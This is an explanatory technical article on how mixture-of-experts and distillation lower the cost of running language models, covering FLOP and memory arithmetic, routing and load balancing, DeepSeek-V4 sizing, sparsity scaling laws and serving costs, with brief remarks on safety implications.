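# Mixture-of-experts and distillation: cheaper AI inference and what it means for safety

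## What running a language model costs, and how the two techniques lower it

Mixture of experts and distillation are two techniques for making large language models cheaper to run. A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next fragment. It writes by choosing one fragment, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. In a mixture-of-experts model, or sparse model, each fragment passes through only a small part of the network. Distillation trains a cheap model, the student, to imitate an expensive one, the teacher, and so acquire much of its ability. Developers can use either technique or both. Both matter for AI safety because they affect what researchers can inspect inside a model, which version of it they test and how many people can afford to run it.

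### Tokens, parameters and arithmetic

A tokenizer first cuts the text into fragments called tokens, which are common words and pieces of rarer ones. Engineers count nearly every later cost per token. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) turned a training set of 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. The ratio varies between tokenizers.

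Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Nearly all of them sit in large matrices, which the model multiplies by a list of numbers representing the current token. The matrices are arranged in layers, each with two main parts. Attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it. The feed-forward block then processes each token separately. This block holds about three quarters of the parameters for a typical layer shape, according to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers. Llama 2-13B, a model from Meta with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, has 8.5 billion in its feed-forward blocks. It is a dense model, meaning that it uses all of its parameters for every token.

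Multiplying by a matrix takes one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Each of these operations is a FLOP, so processing a token costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training costs three times as much. After the forward pass, which produces the prediction, a backward pass computes how the error would change with each weight and with each intermediate value, and each of those two calculations takes as much arithmetic as the forward pass did. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

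- processing one token ≈ 2 × N FLOP
- training ≈ 6 × N × D FLOP

For a sparse model, N counts only the active parameters, the ones a given token passes through. Total parameters, which include every expert, determine how much memory the model needs.

Llama 2-13B therefore needs about 26 billion FLOP per token. A 500-word answer, about 700 tokens, takes about 18 trillion FLOP. Training a model of that size on one trillion tokens would take 7.8 × 10²² FLOP. The rule leaves out the comparisons that attention makes between each token and the earlier ones, which grow with the length of the text. How To Scale Your Model estimates the ratio of this extra arithmetic to the rest as the text length in tokens divided by eight times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents a token). At a width of 8,192, the extra arithmetic equals the rest at about 65,000 tokens, so the rule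 badly understates the work for very long documents.

### Memory and traffic between chips

Arithmetic is often the smallest part of the cost of running a language model. Before a chip can multiply with a weight, it has to fetch the weight from memory, and when a model is too large for one chip, the chips have to pass intermediate results to each other. *Inference economics of language models*, an analysis of serving costs by the research organisation Epoch AI, separates the time for arithmetic, memory and network traffic, and adds the fixed delay of starting each operation. One common exchange between chips takes 30 microseconds even when the message is a single byte.

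Google's TPU v5e chip can perform 240 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. A weight in the usual 16-bit format takes up two bytes, and the chip performs two FLOP with it per token. When processing a single token, the chip therefore calculates for about 1/240 of the time and spends the rest waiting for memory. When it processes 240 tokens for each reading of the weights, calculating takes as long as reading. *All About Transformer Inference*, a later chapter of the same textbook, How To Scale Your Model, derives this threshold and applies it to the two stages of answering a request.

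In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once. Hundreds or thousands of tokens share each reading of the weights, so the speed of the chips' arithmetic limits how fast prefill runs. In decoding, the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. With a single user, the chips must read all 13 billion weights for every token. *SARATHI* (2023), a paper on scheduling the two stages, found that on the hardware it tested, a decoded token took 200 times as much processing time as a prefill token when the system served one request, and 16.7 times as much when it served 18 together.

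Serving requests together is batching, and it is the main remedy. The tokens of many users go through the model in one pass and share the cost of reading the weights. What they cannot share is the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a user's text, which saves the model from recomputing them. Every user has a separate cache and the chips read it again for every new token. At long contexts, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the cache can outgrow the weights themselves. How To Scale Your Model calculates the best possible speeds for Llama 2-13B on eight TPU v5e chips, with 8,192 tokens of text per user:

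| Users in the batch | Milliseconds per token, for each user | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second if the cache were a fifth the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 201 | 240 |
| 16 | 20.3 | 788 | 2,212 |
| 64 | 69.3 | 923 | 3,757 |
| 240 | 249.1 | 964 | 4,529 |

These figures are theoretical ceilings, and with the full-size cache the eight chips could not run the larger batches, because they run out of memory at around 16 users. Bigger batches make each token cheaper but each user's wait longer, so the same model can have quite different costs depending on how fast its provider wants it to respond. The arithmetic alone for the 500-word answer would keep one chip busy for about a tenth of a second, but decoding it for a single user occupies eight chips for three and a half seconds.

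Price lists roughly follow this pattern. *DuoCook* (2026), a benchmark in which models coordinate in a cooking game, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens, $50 per million output tokens, and $1 per million input tokens already in the provider's cache. Prices include margins, so the fivefold gap between input and output prices only loosely indicates the difference in underlying cost.

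### Cost per unit of capability

A technique that halves the cost of a token may save nothing if it also makes the model worse. Comparisons therefore have to hold quality fixed, which is the purpose of cost per unit of capability, the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Researchers who train models usually fix the loss, a measure of how little probability the model gave to the token that came next. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, for instance, define the advantage of a sparse design as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the sparse model needs to reach the same loss. Buyers will find it more useful to compare the cost of reaching a given benchmark score.

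Price per token is a poor measure of what a job costs, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Many now write a long reasoning trace before the answer, and the buyer pays for that too. GPT-6 Astra's token prices are exactly twice those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, yet in one setting of *DuoCook* an episode cost only 17% more with Astra ($5.41) than with Opus ($4.61). The two did not have to reach equal scores, so this compares only their bills. Differences between tokenizers can also make a model with lower token prices cost more to use. In *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of how to choose a model for each request, Qwen-3.5-9B had the same input price as GPT-5-nano and a lower output price, but cost 29% more per query because it split the same input into about twice as many tokens and wrote more.

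Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, cites earlier measurements in which the model with the lower list price actually cost more in roughly one of every three comparisons. Moon ran several models on the 30 problems of a 2026 mathematics contest at the default effort setting and divided each model's total bill by its number of correct answers. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 of the 30 at 2.5 cents per correct answer. Claude Sonnet 5, with five attempts at each problem, got 137 of 150 right at 7.7 cents. Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at 21.6 cents. Its median call cost 10 cents, and one call cost nearly two dollars.

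Thirty problems are too few to establish that Fable is better than Terra. Cost per correct answer also treats all correct answers as interchangeable, but a buyer who needs the two that Terra missed may not get them by paying for more Terra calls. It is safer to compare what the models cost at a fixed score.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined benchmark results with historical prices and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten per year between April 2024 and November 2025. They then looked only at open-weight models, where competition keeps margins thin because anyone may download and serve them, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. This left a decline of about a factor of three per year, which they attribute to better algorithms. The estimate is rough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*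 (2026), which uses it as an input, gives 3.22 with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. The figure includes the effects of mixture of experts, distillation, better training data and much else, and nobody has cleanly separated their shares. Over the same period, the price of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because those models were larger and generated more text.

### Mixture of experts

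A sparse model replaces the single feed-forward block in a layer with many parallel blocks, called experts. A small learned component, the router, scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores process it. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by the router's scores. This design is useful because the model can store far more parameters than it uses for any one token.

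The term "mixture of experts" predates the technique's use to save computation. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) trained separate networks so that each learned to handle part of the data. They showed that this procedure divided a vowel-recognition task into subtasks that very simple networks could solve. In these classical mixtures, every expert contributed to every output, so adding experts increased the computation needed for each output.

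*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) introduced the sparse version for large language models, with layers of up to thousands of experts that used only a handful per input. The high-capacity model that needed the least computation had 4.3 billion parameters, against 151 million in the best earlier system, but used only 6% as much computation per word. It still predicted text slightly better after the same number of passes through the data. The researchers also ran into the main difficulty, which is that each expert processes only a small part of a batch. If the router picks k of n experts for each token, a batch of b tokens gives each expert only about k × b / n tokens. With 4 of 256 experts chosen, a batch of 1,024 tokens gives each expert about 16, which loses much of the benefit of sharing each reading of the weights across tokens. Placing experts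 on different chips also adds network traffic, since tokens have to travel to their experts and back in every such layer.

Tian and colleagues trained a sparse model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters on one trillion tokens, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same data. The sparse model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute. But it has nearly three times as many weights, which take up about 35 gigabytes in 16-bit format, compared with 12 for the dense model. Because memory often limits decoding, a sevenfold saving in FLOP may not cut the cost sevenfold.

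Market data support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among open-weight models, Gundlach and colleagues found that sparse models offered the best value at moderate and high levels of spending, and dense models at the lowest levels of accuracy. The researchers do not attribute the gap to architecture, because the sparse models in their sample were often newer and may have had better data and training.

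### Distillation

Distillation changes what a network learns from without changing its design. In ordinary training, a language model learns to give high probability to the one token that came next in a text. A student model can instead learn from the probabilities that the teacher model gives to all possible next tokens. These carry much more information per example because they include the teacher's estimate of how plausible each alternative is. If these probabilities are unavailable, the student can train on text that the teacher generated.

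Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and credited Rich Caruana's group with an earlier form. Their first test used images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller one made 146 when trained in the ordinary way, but 74 when trained to match the large network's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training data. After they corrected one setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set. It had learned about threes from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

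A smaller student needs less arithmetic and has fewer weights to store and read, so distillation can reduce the memory use that sparsity increases. But training the student and running the teacher take compute beforehand, and the student usually lacks some of the teacher's ability. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tested students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that distillation uses compute more efficiently than ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or will have other uses, and only if the student's training budget stays below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Given enough data or compute, ordinary training does at least as well.

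### The two together, and what follows for safety

The two techniques combine easily because distillation requires running the teacher, and a sparse teacher takes less compute to run. Suppose a sparse teacher activates 20 billion parameters per token and matches a dense model with 140 billion, the sevenfold advantage that Tian and colleagues measured. For each training token, the teacher uses 40 billion FLOP to compute its probabilities, and a student with 4 billion active parameters uses 24 billion to learn from them. The total is 64 billion FLOP, compared with 304 billion if the teacher were dense. If the teacher also has to generate the training text, decoding costs more than these FLOP counts suggest. The student can be sparse too, in which case its total parameter count might be much larger than 4 billion.

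Both techniques raise safety questions, including whether people can understand the resulting model. A router leaves a record of which experts handled each token. This record seems useful for explaining the model's behaviour, but it may reveal less than it appears to. With distillation, the concern is that a student model could pick up unwanted traits from its teacher. Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise handwritten 3s from data that contained none, so a student might also pick up traits that don't appear in its training data.

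Test results may also not hold for the model the public uses if a developer tests the teacher and then serves the student. The two may respond differently to harmful requests even where their benchmark scores match.

When the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls, more people can obtain that capability, including people whom a developer would refuse. How far access widens depends on whether the model needs less computation or less memory. A sparse model uses only a few of its parameters at a time but still needs enough memory for all of them, while a small distilled model may run on a single ordinary machine.

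## Building a sparse model: routing, balance and how many experts to use

Before training a sparse model, its developer chooses the number of experts in each layer, their size, and how many of them process each token. These choices determine how much memory the model needs and how little of it each token uses. More experts usually give a better model for the same amount of computation, but they also make training more fragile, because the router has to learn which experts to use while the experts are still learning.

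### One layer, step by step

A token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, u. For every expert i, the router holds a list of the same length, e_i, which training adjusts like any other weights. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, give formulas for what happens next:

1. The router multiplies u and e_i entry by entry, adds up the products (written u · e_i) and passes the sum through a function G, which turns it into a positive score: s_i = G(u · e_i).
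2. The k experts with the highest scores process the token. The others do nothing.
3. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by that expert's score and adds the results to the original list: h = u + Σ s_i × FFN_i(u). The sum runs over the k chosen experts, and FFN_i is the feed-forward block of expert i.

Many recent models add a shared expert, which processes every token without going through the router. It is meant to learn what all text has in common, so that the routed experts don't each have to. Some designs also divide the chosen experts' scores by their sum, so that the weights add up to one. The models Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) trained for *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* have both features.

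Take a layer with four routed experts, of which two process each token, and one shared expert. Let G be the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The table follows a single entry of the token's list:

| Expert | u · e_i | Score | Weight | Output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.546 | 3.0 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.622 | none | none | none |
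| 3 | −1.0 | 0.269 | none | none | none |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.454 | −1.0 | −0.45 |

If this entry of u is 2.0 and the shared expert's output is 0.5, the layer passes on 2.0 + 0.5 + 1.64 − 0.45 = 3.69.

The second step is abrupt. Expert 2's score could rise from 0.622 to 0.730 without changing the result, but at 0.732 it would replace expert 4. Very small changes in the weights, or in how the software rounds numbers, can therefore send a token to a different expert. This causes several of the problems described below.

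### The size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives enough detail to reconstruct the size of its larger model, V4-Pro. The model has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. Each layer has 384 routed experts and one shared expert, and six of the routed experts process each token. An expert consists of three matrices. Two of them turn the token's 7,168 numbers into 3,072 (one acts as a gate that scales the other's results), and the third turns the 3,072 back into 7,168. That makes 3 × 7,168 × 3,072, or about 66 million weights per expert. It follows that:

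- all routed experts ≈ 384 × 61 × 66 million ≈ 1.55 trillion weights
- all shared experts ≈ 61 × 66 million ≈ 4 billion weights
- experts active for one token ≈ (6 + 1) × 61 × 66 million ≈ 28 billion weights

DeepSeek reports that the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Of those active parameters, 21 billion are outside the experts, in attention and other parts that every token uses. Adding them to the parameters in all the experts gives 1.57 trillion, which rounds to the published total. The parameters outside the experts are therefore little more than 1% of the model's total, but over 40% of those active for each token.

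The smaller V4-Flash has 43 layers, a width of 4,096 and 256 routed experts of inner width 2,048. By the same calculation, routed experts account for 277 billion of its 284 billion parameters, and 7.6 billion of its 13 billion active parameters are expert weights.

V4-Pro has two less common features. Its function G is the square root of ln(1 + e^x), so its scores can exceed 1, unlike those of the sigmoid. In its first three layers, a fixed formula rather than a learned router assigns experts to each token according to the token's number in the vocabulary, so a given token always goes to the same experts, whatever the surrounding text.

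Each routed expert learns from only a small part of the training text. V4-Pro's training batches grew to 94.4 million tokens, of which an average routed expert received 6/384, or about 1.5 million. Over all 33 trillion training tokens, it received about half a trillion. Tian and colleagues found that at high compute, the best batch size is considerably larger for sparse models than for dense ones, which they attribute to each expert receiving only a fraction of the tokens.

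### How routing collapses

The averages above assume that the router spreads tokens evenly, which it doesn't do by itself. Early in training, some experts happen to be slightly more useful than others. The router sends them more tokens, so they learn faster, and the router then sends them still more. This can lead to routing collapse, in which a few experts get nearly all the tokens.

Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, worked out mathematically why a neglected expert recovers slowly. They studied routers that convert scores into probabilities that add up to one. When an expert's probability p is small, a change in its score barely changes p, and the training signal that reaches the score is proportional to p. With two experts and a steady advantage for the neglected one, its probability therefore grows at a rate proportional to p², and its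 recovery time is proportional to 1/p. An expert at 0.1% needs about ten times as long to recover as one at 1%.

In the simplified model, where the experts can take on any output, every expert eventually settles at a probability above zero. But if the experts adapt slowly enough, the concentration can last for any fixed length of training. The model also lets every expert contribute a little to every token, whereas in a real sparse layer an expert outside the top k doesn't process the token or learn from it.

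A collapsed layer still takes up all its memory but has lost most of its useful capacity. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) adds that the overused experts become bottlenecks. If the experts are on different chips, the less busy chips have to wait for the busiest one. The problem may affect only some layers. *Beyond Independent Optimization* (2026), a survey of methods for running models on small devices, cites an experiment in which roughly a third of the sparse layers drifted towards a single expert when balancing was weak.

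### Keeping the load even

The older remedy is a balancing loss, a penalty that training minimizes along with the prediction error. Wang and colleagues write it as α × Σ f_i × P_i, summed over all experts. Here f_i is the number of tokens that expert i received divided by its share under an even split, P_i is the expert's average score, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If the scores for each token add up to one, a perfectly even load makes the sum 1. If a layer like V4-Pro's sent every token to the same six of its 384 experts, with the total score split evenly among them, each of the six would have f_i = 64 and P_i = 1/6, and the sum would be 64. Token counts don't change smoothly with the weights, so training can reduce the penalty only through the scores, and it pushes down hardest on those of the busiest experts.

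But this push is unrelated to predicting text. When Wang and colleagues varied α between 0 and 0.01, low values let the routing collapse and high values made the model's predictions noticeably worse.

Their alternative adds a bias to each expert's score, but only when the layer chooses the top k. The weights in the third step still use the original scores. All biases start at zero. After each batch, the training program counts the tokens each expert received, then lowers the bias by 0.001 for every expert above the average and raises it by 0.001 for every expert below.

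In the four-expert example, suppose expert 4, which scored 0.731 for the token, is persistently overloaded, and expert 2, which scored 0.622, is persistently underloaded. The gap between their biased scores shrinks by 0.002 per batch, so if nothing else changes, expert 2 replaces expert 4 for this token after 55 batches. The weight on expert 2's output is still based on 0.622, its score without the bias.

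| Model size | Method | Perplexity (lower is better) | Excess load on the busiest expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Balancing loss | 9.56 | 72% |
| 1 billion | Bias | 9.50 | 4% |
| 3 billion | Balancing loss | 7.97 | 52% |
| 3 billion | Bias | 7.92 | 4% |

These are the results from Wang and colleagues, who trained the two sizes on 100 and 200 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. The last column compares the busiest expert's load with an even share, averaged over layers. Prediction improves by less than 1%, but balance improves a lot. If every expert had its own chip, an excess of 72% would make the expert part of the layer take 72% longer than necessary. When the biases were adjusted by 0.0001 per batch, they took too long to catch up, and at 0.01 they kept overshooting late in training.

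The biases depend only on the load in earlier batches because a language model must predict each token without using the ones that follow. If the load from the current text affected the routing, later tokens could influence how the layer processes earlier ones. Expert choice, a method in which each expert selects a fixed number of tokens, has this flaw. It balances the load perfectly, but Wang and colleagues calculate that in a nine-layer model with 16 experts and two per token, it could leak more than 50 bits of information per token, easily enough to identify the next one.

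DeepSeek used the bias method for both V4 models, with the same step of 0.001. It kept a balancing loss with a very small weight, 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. Sarkar and colleagues needed a further measure to keep their runs stable. They added random noise to the scores when listing candidate experts, then chose the final k from that list using the scores without noise. Experts that narrowly miss the top k therefore get some tokens and a chance to improve, but noise alone can't get experts with very low scores chosen.

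The simplest way to check for routing problems is to count the tokens each expert handles. *Beyond Independent Optimization* suggests flagging any expert that handles less than k/N of the tokens, where k is the number of experts used per token and N is the total number of experts. For V4-Pro that is 6/384, or 1.6%. Because k/N is the average, some experts fall below it whenever the load is uneven, and the survey treats a flag as a reason to look closer. Tokens should also be counted separately for each layer, since an average over the whole model can hide a few collapsed layers. Xu and colleagues point out that even when the totals look balanced, the router may be locked into a few experts for each input, with different inputs using different experts.

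### Loss spikes

While training the V4 models, DeepSeek's engineers ran into repeated loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the prediction error. They could resume training from an earlier saved version, but the spikes returned. They found that the spikes always came with outliers, extremely large values inside the sparse layers, and that routing seemed to make the outliers worse.

DeepSeek broke this cycle by routing with older parameters, a method it calls Anticipatory Routing. At training step t, the model chooses experts using its weights from some steps earlier and does all its other calculations with its current weights, so a bad update can't change the routing immediately. To avoid keeping two sets of weights in memory, the system fetches the data for step t ahead of time, runs the older model over it once and saves only the list of chosen experts. Training takes about 20% longer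 while Anticipatory Routing is on, so a monitor switches it on only after a spike, together with a short rollback, and switches it off again after a while. The overall slowdown is negligible.

The second measure limits the values inside each expert, where two matrices feed the inner layer. It keeps the output of one matrix between −10 and 10 and caps the output of the other, the gate, at 10. DeepSeek says both measures worked without making the model worse, but that it doesn't fully understand why.

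Large sparse models can train without such spikes. *Kimi K2* (2025), a report by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model with 1.04 trillion total and 32.6 billion active parameters that trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with no spikes. Its developers had seen a different instability in a smaller test model, where the raw scores that attention uses to weigh earlier tokens rose above 1,000. When training K2, they shrank the weights that produce these scores whenever a score exceeded 100. K2 differs from the model that had spikes in too many ways to say why it had none.

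Routing can also fail after this first and longest phase of training, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward good answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to that phase, traces most cases of collapse to routing that changes between updates. Reinforcement learning compares the probability the updated model gives a token with the probability from the version that wrote it. If the token now goes to different experts, the ratio of the two can jump for reasons unrelated to the answer's quality. A method called GSPO reduces the problem by comparing whole answers instead of single tokens.

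Another cause lies in the software rather than the learning method. Developers often generate the answers with one program and train on them with another, and the two can implement the router slightly differently, so that the model generates an answer with one set of experts and is trained on it with another. Logging which experts each program picks for the same text would expose the mismatch. The same check is useful for the program that serves the public, because if it routes differently from the training program, users get a slightly different model from the one the developer trained.

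### How much training compute sparsity saves

Tian and colleagues trained over 300 models to measure what they call efficiency leverage, the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute a sparse model needs to reach the same loss. In their main experiment, they fixed the number and size of the active experts and varied the total number of experts from 2 to 256, so the arithmetic per token stayed the same. The loss fell with every reduction in the activation ratio, the share of experts that are active, down to 0.8%, the lowest they tested. The advantage over dense models also grew with the training budget.

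They summarised the results in a formula:

- leverage = (A + 0.0163)^x
- x = 1.23 − 0.0761 × log₁₀ C − 0.117 × log₂ G + 0.0167 × (log₂ G)²

A is the activation ratio, C the training compute in FLOP, and G the granularity, which is twice the model's width divided by the inner width of an expert. High granularity means many small experts. (The choice of logarithms here is the one that reproduces the paper's results, and the first line leaves out a negligible term.) For a budget of 10²² FLOP and a granularity of 12, the formula gives:

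| Activation ratio | Expert weights stored per weight used | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 2.4 |
| 12.5% | 8 | 3.6 |
| 6.3% | 16 | 5.2 |
| 3.1% | 32 | 7.2 |
| 1.6% | 64 | 9.3 |
| 0.8% | 128 | 11.2 |

Each row doubles the memory the experts need, but the percentage gain in leverage shrinks from about 50% for the first doubling to 20% for the last.

The formula is based on models trained with at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP each. The larger-scale test was the sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters, which used about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, some 17 times more. It matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters to within 0.01 in final loss, using less than a seventh of the compute. This is good evidence for leverage of about seven at that scale, but weaker evidence for models like V4-Pro, whose training took far more compute.

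Other design choices had smaller effects. The best granularity was around 12, and making the experts larger or smaller raised the loss. When the load was poorly balanced, the best expert size was larger. One shared expert was about right for large training runs. Replacing the first few sparse layers with dense ones barely changed the loss and helped balance the load.

K2's developers reached a similar conclusion in their own small-scale experiments. With eight experts active, a model with 64 experts per layer needed 1.69 times as much compute as one with 384 to reach the same loss. The figure was 1.39 times with 128 experts and 1.15 times with 256. More experts would have lowered the loss further, but the developers stopped at 384 to avoid making the infrastructure more complex.

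Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, seem to contradict this, but they held a different quantity fixed. Tian and colleagues fixed the arithmetic per token and let the model grow. Zhao and colleagues fixed the total size and varied how much of it each token uses, so their denser models also did more arithmetic per token. From 446 experiments they conclude that a model can be too sparse, and that loss is lowest when it uses between 20% of its parameters (for a model with a trillion in total) and 43% (for one with 20 billion). Their comparison is the relevant one for a developer who is short of memory, while Tian and colleagues' is relevant for one who is short of compute. After taking cost into account, Zhao and colleagues recommended using 5% to 9% of the parameters, with about seven active experts. Their largest models had 9 billion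 parameters, so the advice for a trillion is a long extrapolation.

A developer also has to divide the arithmetic between the experts and attention. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* that the best share for the experts rises with the compute budget, but more slowly in very sparse models. Getting the split slightly wrong probably makes little difference, since in the experiments by Tian and colleagues, attention could take anywhere from 20% to 50% of the arithmetic with minimal effect on the loss.

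### The best design on a real cluster

All of these savings are measured in FLOP, but a developer pays for chips and time. To measure the difference, Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon fitted a formula for the loss to roughly 150 training runs and built a second model that predicts how fast a given design trains on a given set of chips. They measure sparsity as the share of parameters that the model doesn't use for each token.

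When they counted only FLOP, they found, as Tian and colleagues had, that the sparsest design in the tested range was always the best. But on 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips, the sparsest design took 1.70 times as long per FLOP as the densest. Sparser models take longer because they have more weights to fit into memory, they split the work into smaller pieces, and the chips spend more of their time passing tokens to each other.

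In one example, a cluster of 32 chips has five days to train a model. If the calculation counts only FLOP, the best design leaves 98.5% of its parameters unused for each token, but at that sparsity the cluster is too slow to finish the planned training in time. When the calculation also includes speed, the best design is less sparse and its predicted loss is 0.031 lower. Across clusters of 128 to 1,024 chips and training times of 10 to 40 days, the best design left between 91.5% and 96.3% of its parameters unused, with no clear trend as the compute budget grew.

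The fastest design wasn't the best one either. With 256 chips for 20 days, a model with 32 experts per layer would get about 58% more useful arithmetic out of the hardware than the 96-expert model that Sarkar and colleagues' method selected, but it would end up with a higher loss.

Sarkar and colleagues trained four of the candidate designs, with up to 250 billion parameters, and the order of their measured speeds matched the predictions. The model with 126 billion parameters led for most of the run when the models were compared by FLOP, but the one with 250 billion took the lead much earlier when they were compared by hardware time. This supports counting hardware time, but it doesn't confirm that the best sparsity lies in the middle, because the winner on hardware time was the sparser of the two. It also had larger experts, which run more efficiently. The optimum rests on predictions, some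 of them for training runs about 150 times larger than any used to fit the formula. Sarkar and colleagues also note that they assumed fairly basic training software. Better software could reduce the penalty for sparse designs.

Published models are close to the upper end of their range or slightly beyond it:

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Active experts (routed + shared) | Activation ratio | Parameters unused per token |
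|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 8 + 1 | 3.5% | 94.5% |
| Tian and colleagues' test model | 384 | 12 + 1 | 3.4% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 256 | 6 + 1 | 2.7% | 95.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 384 | 8 + 1 | 2.3% | 96.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 + 1 | 1.8% | 96.9% |

K2 and V4-Pro have different activation ratios but leave the same share of parameters unused, because attention and the other dense parts also count towards the active total. In papers, "sparsity" may mean either of these measures or a third. *Kimi K2* uses the third, the number of routed experts divided by the number active, which is 48 for K2 and would be 64 for V4-Pro.

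These calculations all leave out the cost of running the finished model, which can be a reason to choose a design that isn't the cheapest to train.

### What a small active model lacks

Models with equal loss can still differ in ability on particular tasks. Tian and colleagues' sparse model scored slightly higher on average than its dense counterpart, 45.5 to 44.0. It scored 35.7 to the dense model's 48.0 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, but 51.8 to 35.4 on HumanEval-Plus, a programming test. A single pair of models can't show whether sparsity causes such gaps, but the gaps are too large to ignore when someone describes a sparse model as "equivalent" to a dense one.

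*DeepSeek-V4* compares three larger models under identical conditions, all sparse. They are base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had any training in answering users:

| Test | V3.2 (37 billion active, 671 billion total) | V4-Flash (13 billion active, 284 billion total) | V4-Pro (49 billion active, 1.6 trillion total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 88.2 | 88.6 | 88.7 |
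| BBH (reasoning) | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 87.8 | 88.7 | 90.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.1 | 90.8 | 92.6 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 |
| LongBench-V2 (long documents) | 40.2 | 44.7 | 51.5 |
| FACTS Parametric (factual recall) | 27.1 | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |

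Flash has about a quarter of Pro's active parameters and scores within two points of it on the first four tests, but Pro scores nearly twice as high on the two tests of factual recall. Part of this contrast comes from the tests themselves, since models that all score close to 90 have little room to differ. Even so, the gaps in factual recall are by far the largest in the table, at 29 points on FACTS Parametric and 25 on SimpleQA Verified, which asks short questions with a single correct answer.

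The table is consistent with the idea that active parameters determine how well a model reasons and total parameters how much it knows, but it can't prove this because Pro has more of both than Flash. V3.2 fits the idea less well. It has more than twice as many total parameters as Flash and nearly three times as many active ones, yet it recalls slightly fewer facts. Flash's newer data and training methods evidently made up for its much smaller size.

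DeepSeek attributes Flash's weaker knowledge to its smaller size. After further training, Flash reached results comparable to Pro's on reasoning tasks when allowed longer reasoning traces. Longer reasoning helps much less with knowledge, because it can't recover an obscure name or date that the model's weights don't contain. Someone who judged the two models by their reasoning scores would underestimate Pro's advantage in knowledge.

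## Serving a sparse model: what each token costs

Tokens in a batch can share each reading of the weights, but this saves less in a sparse model than in a dense one. Each additional token may need experts that no other token in the batch uses, so the server reads more of the weights as the batch grows, until it is reading nearly the whole model.

### How many experts a batch touches

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's router picks 6 of 384 experts in each layer, so an average expert has a 1 in 64 chance of receiving a given token. Suppose the router uses all experts equally often and each token's choice is independent of the others. A batch of B tokens then misses a particular expert with probability (1 − 6/384)^B, which gives:

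- expected share of experts touched = 1 − (1 − 6/384)^B

The table applies this to all 61 layers. It assumes half a byte per weight because DeepSeek distributes the routed experts in a 4-bit format, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a profile of the model by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis.

| Tokens in the batch | Experts touched | Expert weights read (GB) | GB read per token | Tokens per touched expert |
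|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| 8 | 11.8% | 92 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 64 | 63.5% | 491 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 99.1% | 767 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| 19,200 | 100% | 774 | 0.04 | 300 |

Processing 64 tokens together instead of one would cut the amount of weight data a dense model reads per token by a factor of 64, but for this sparse model it cuts that amount by about a third.

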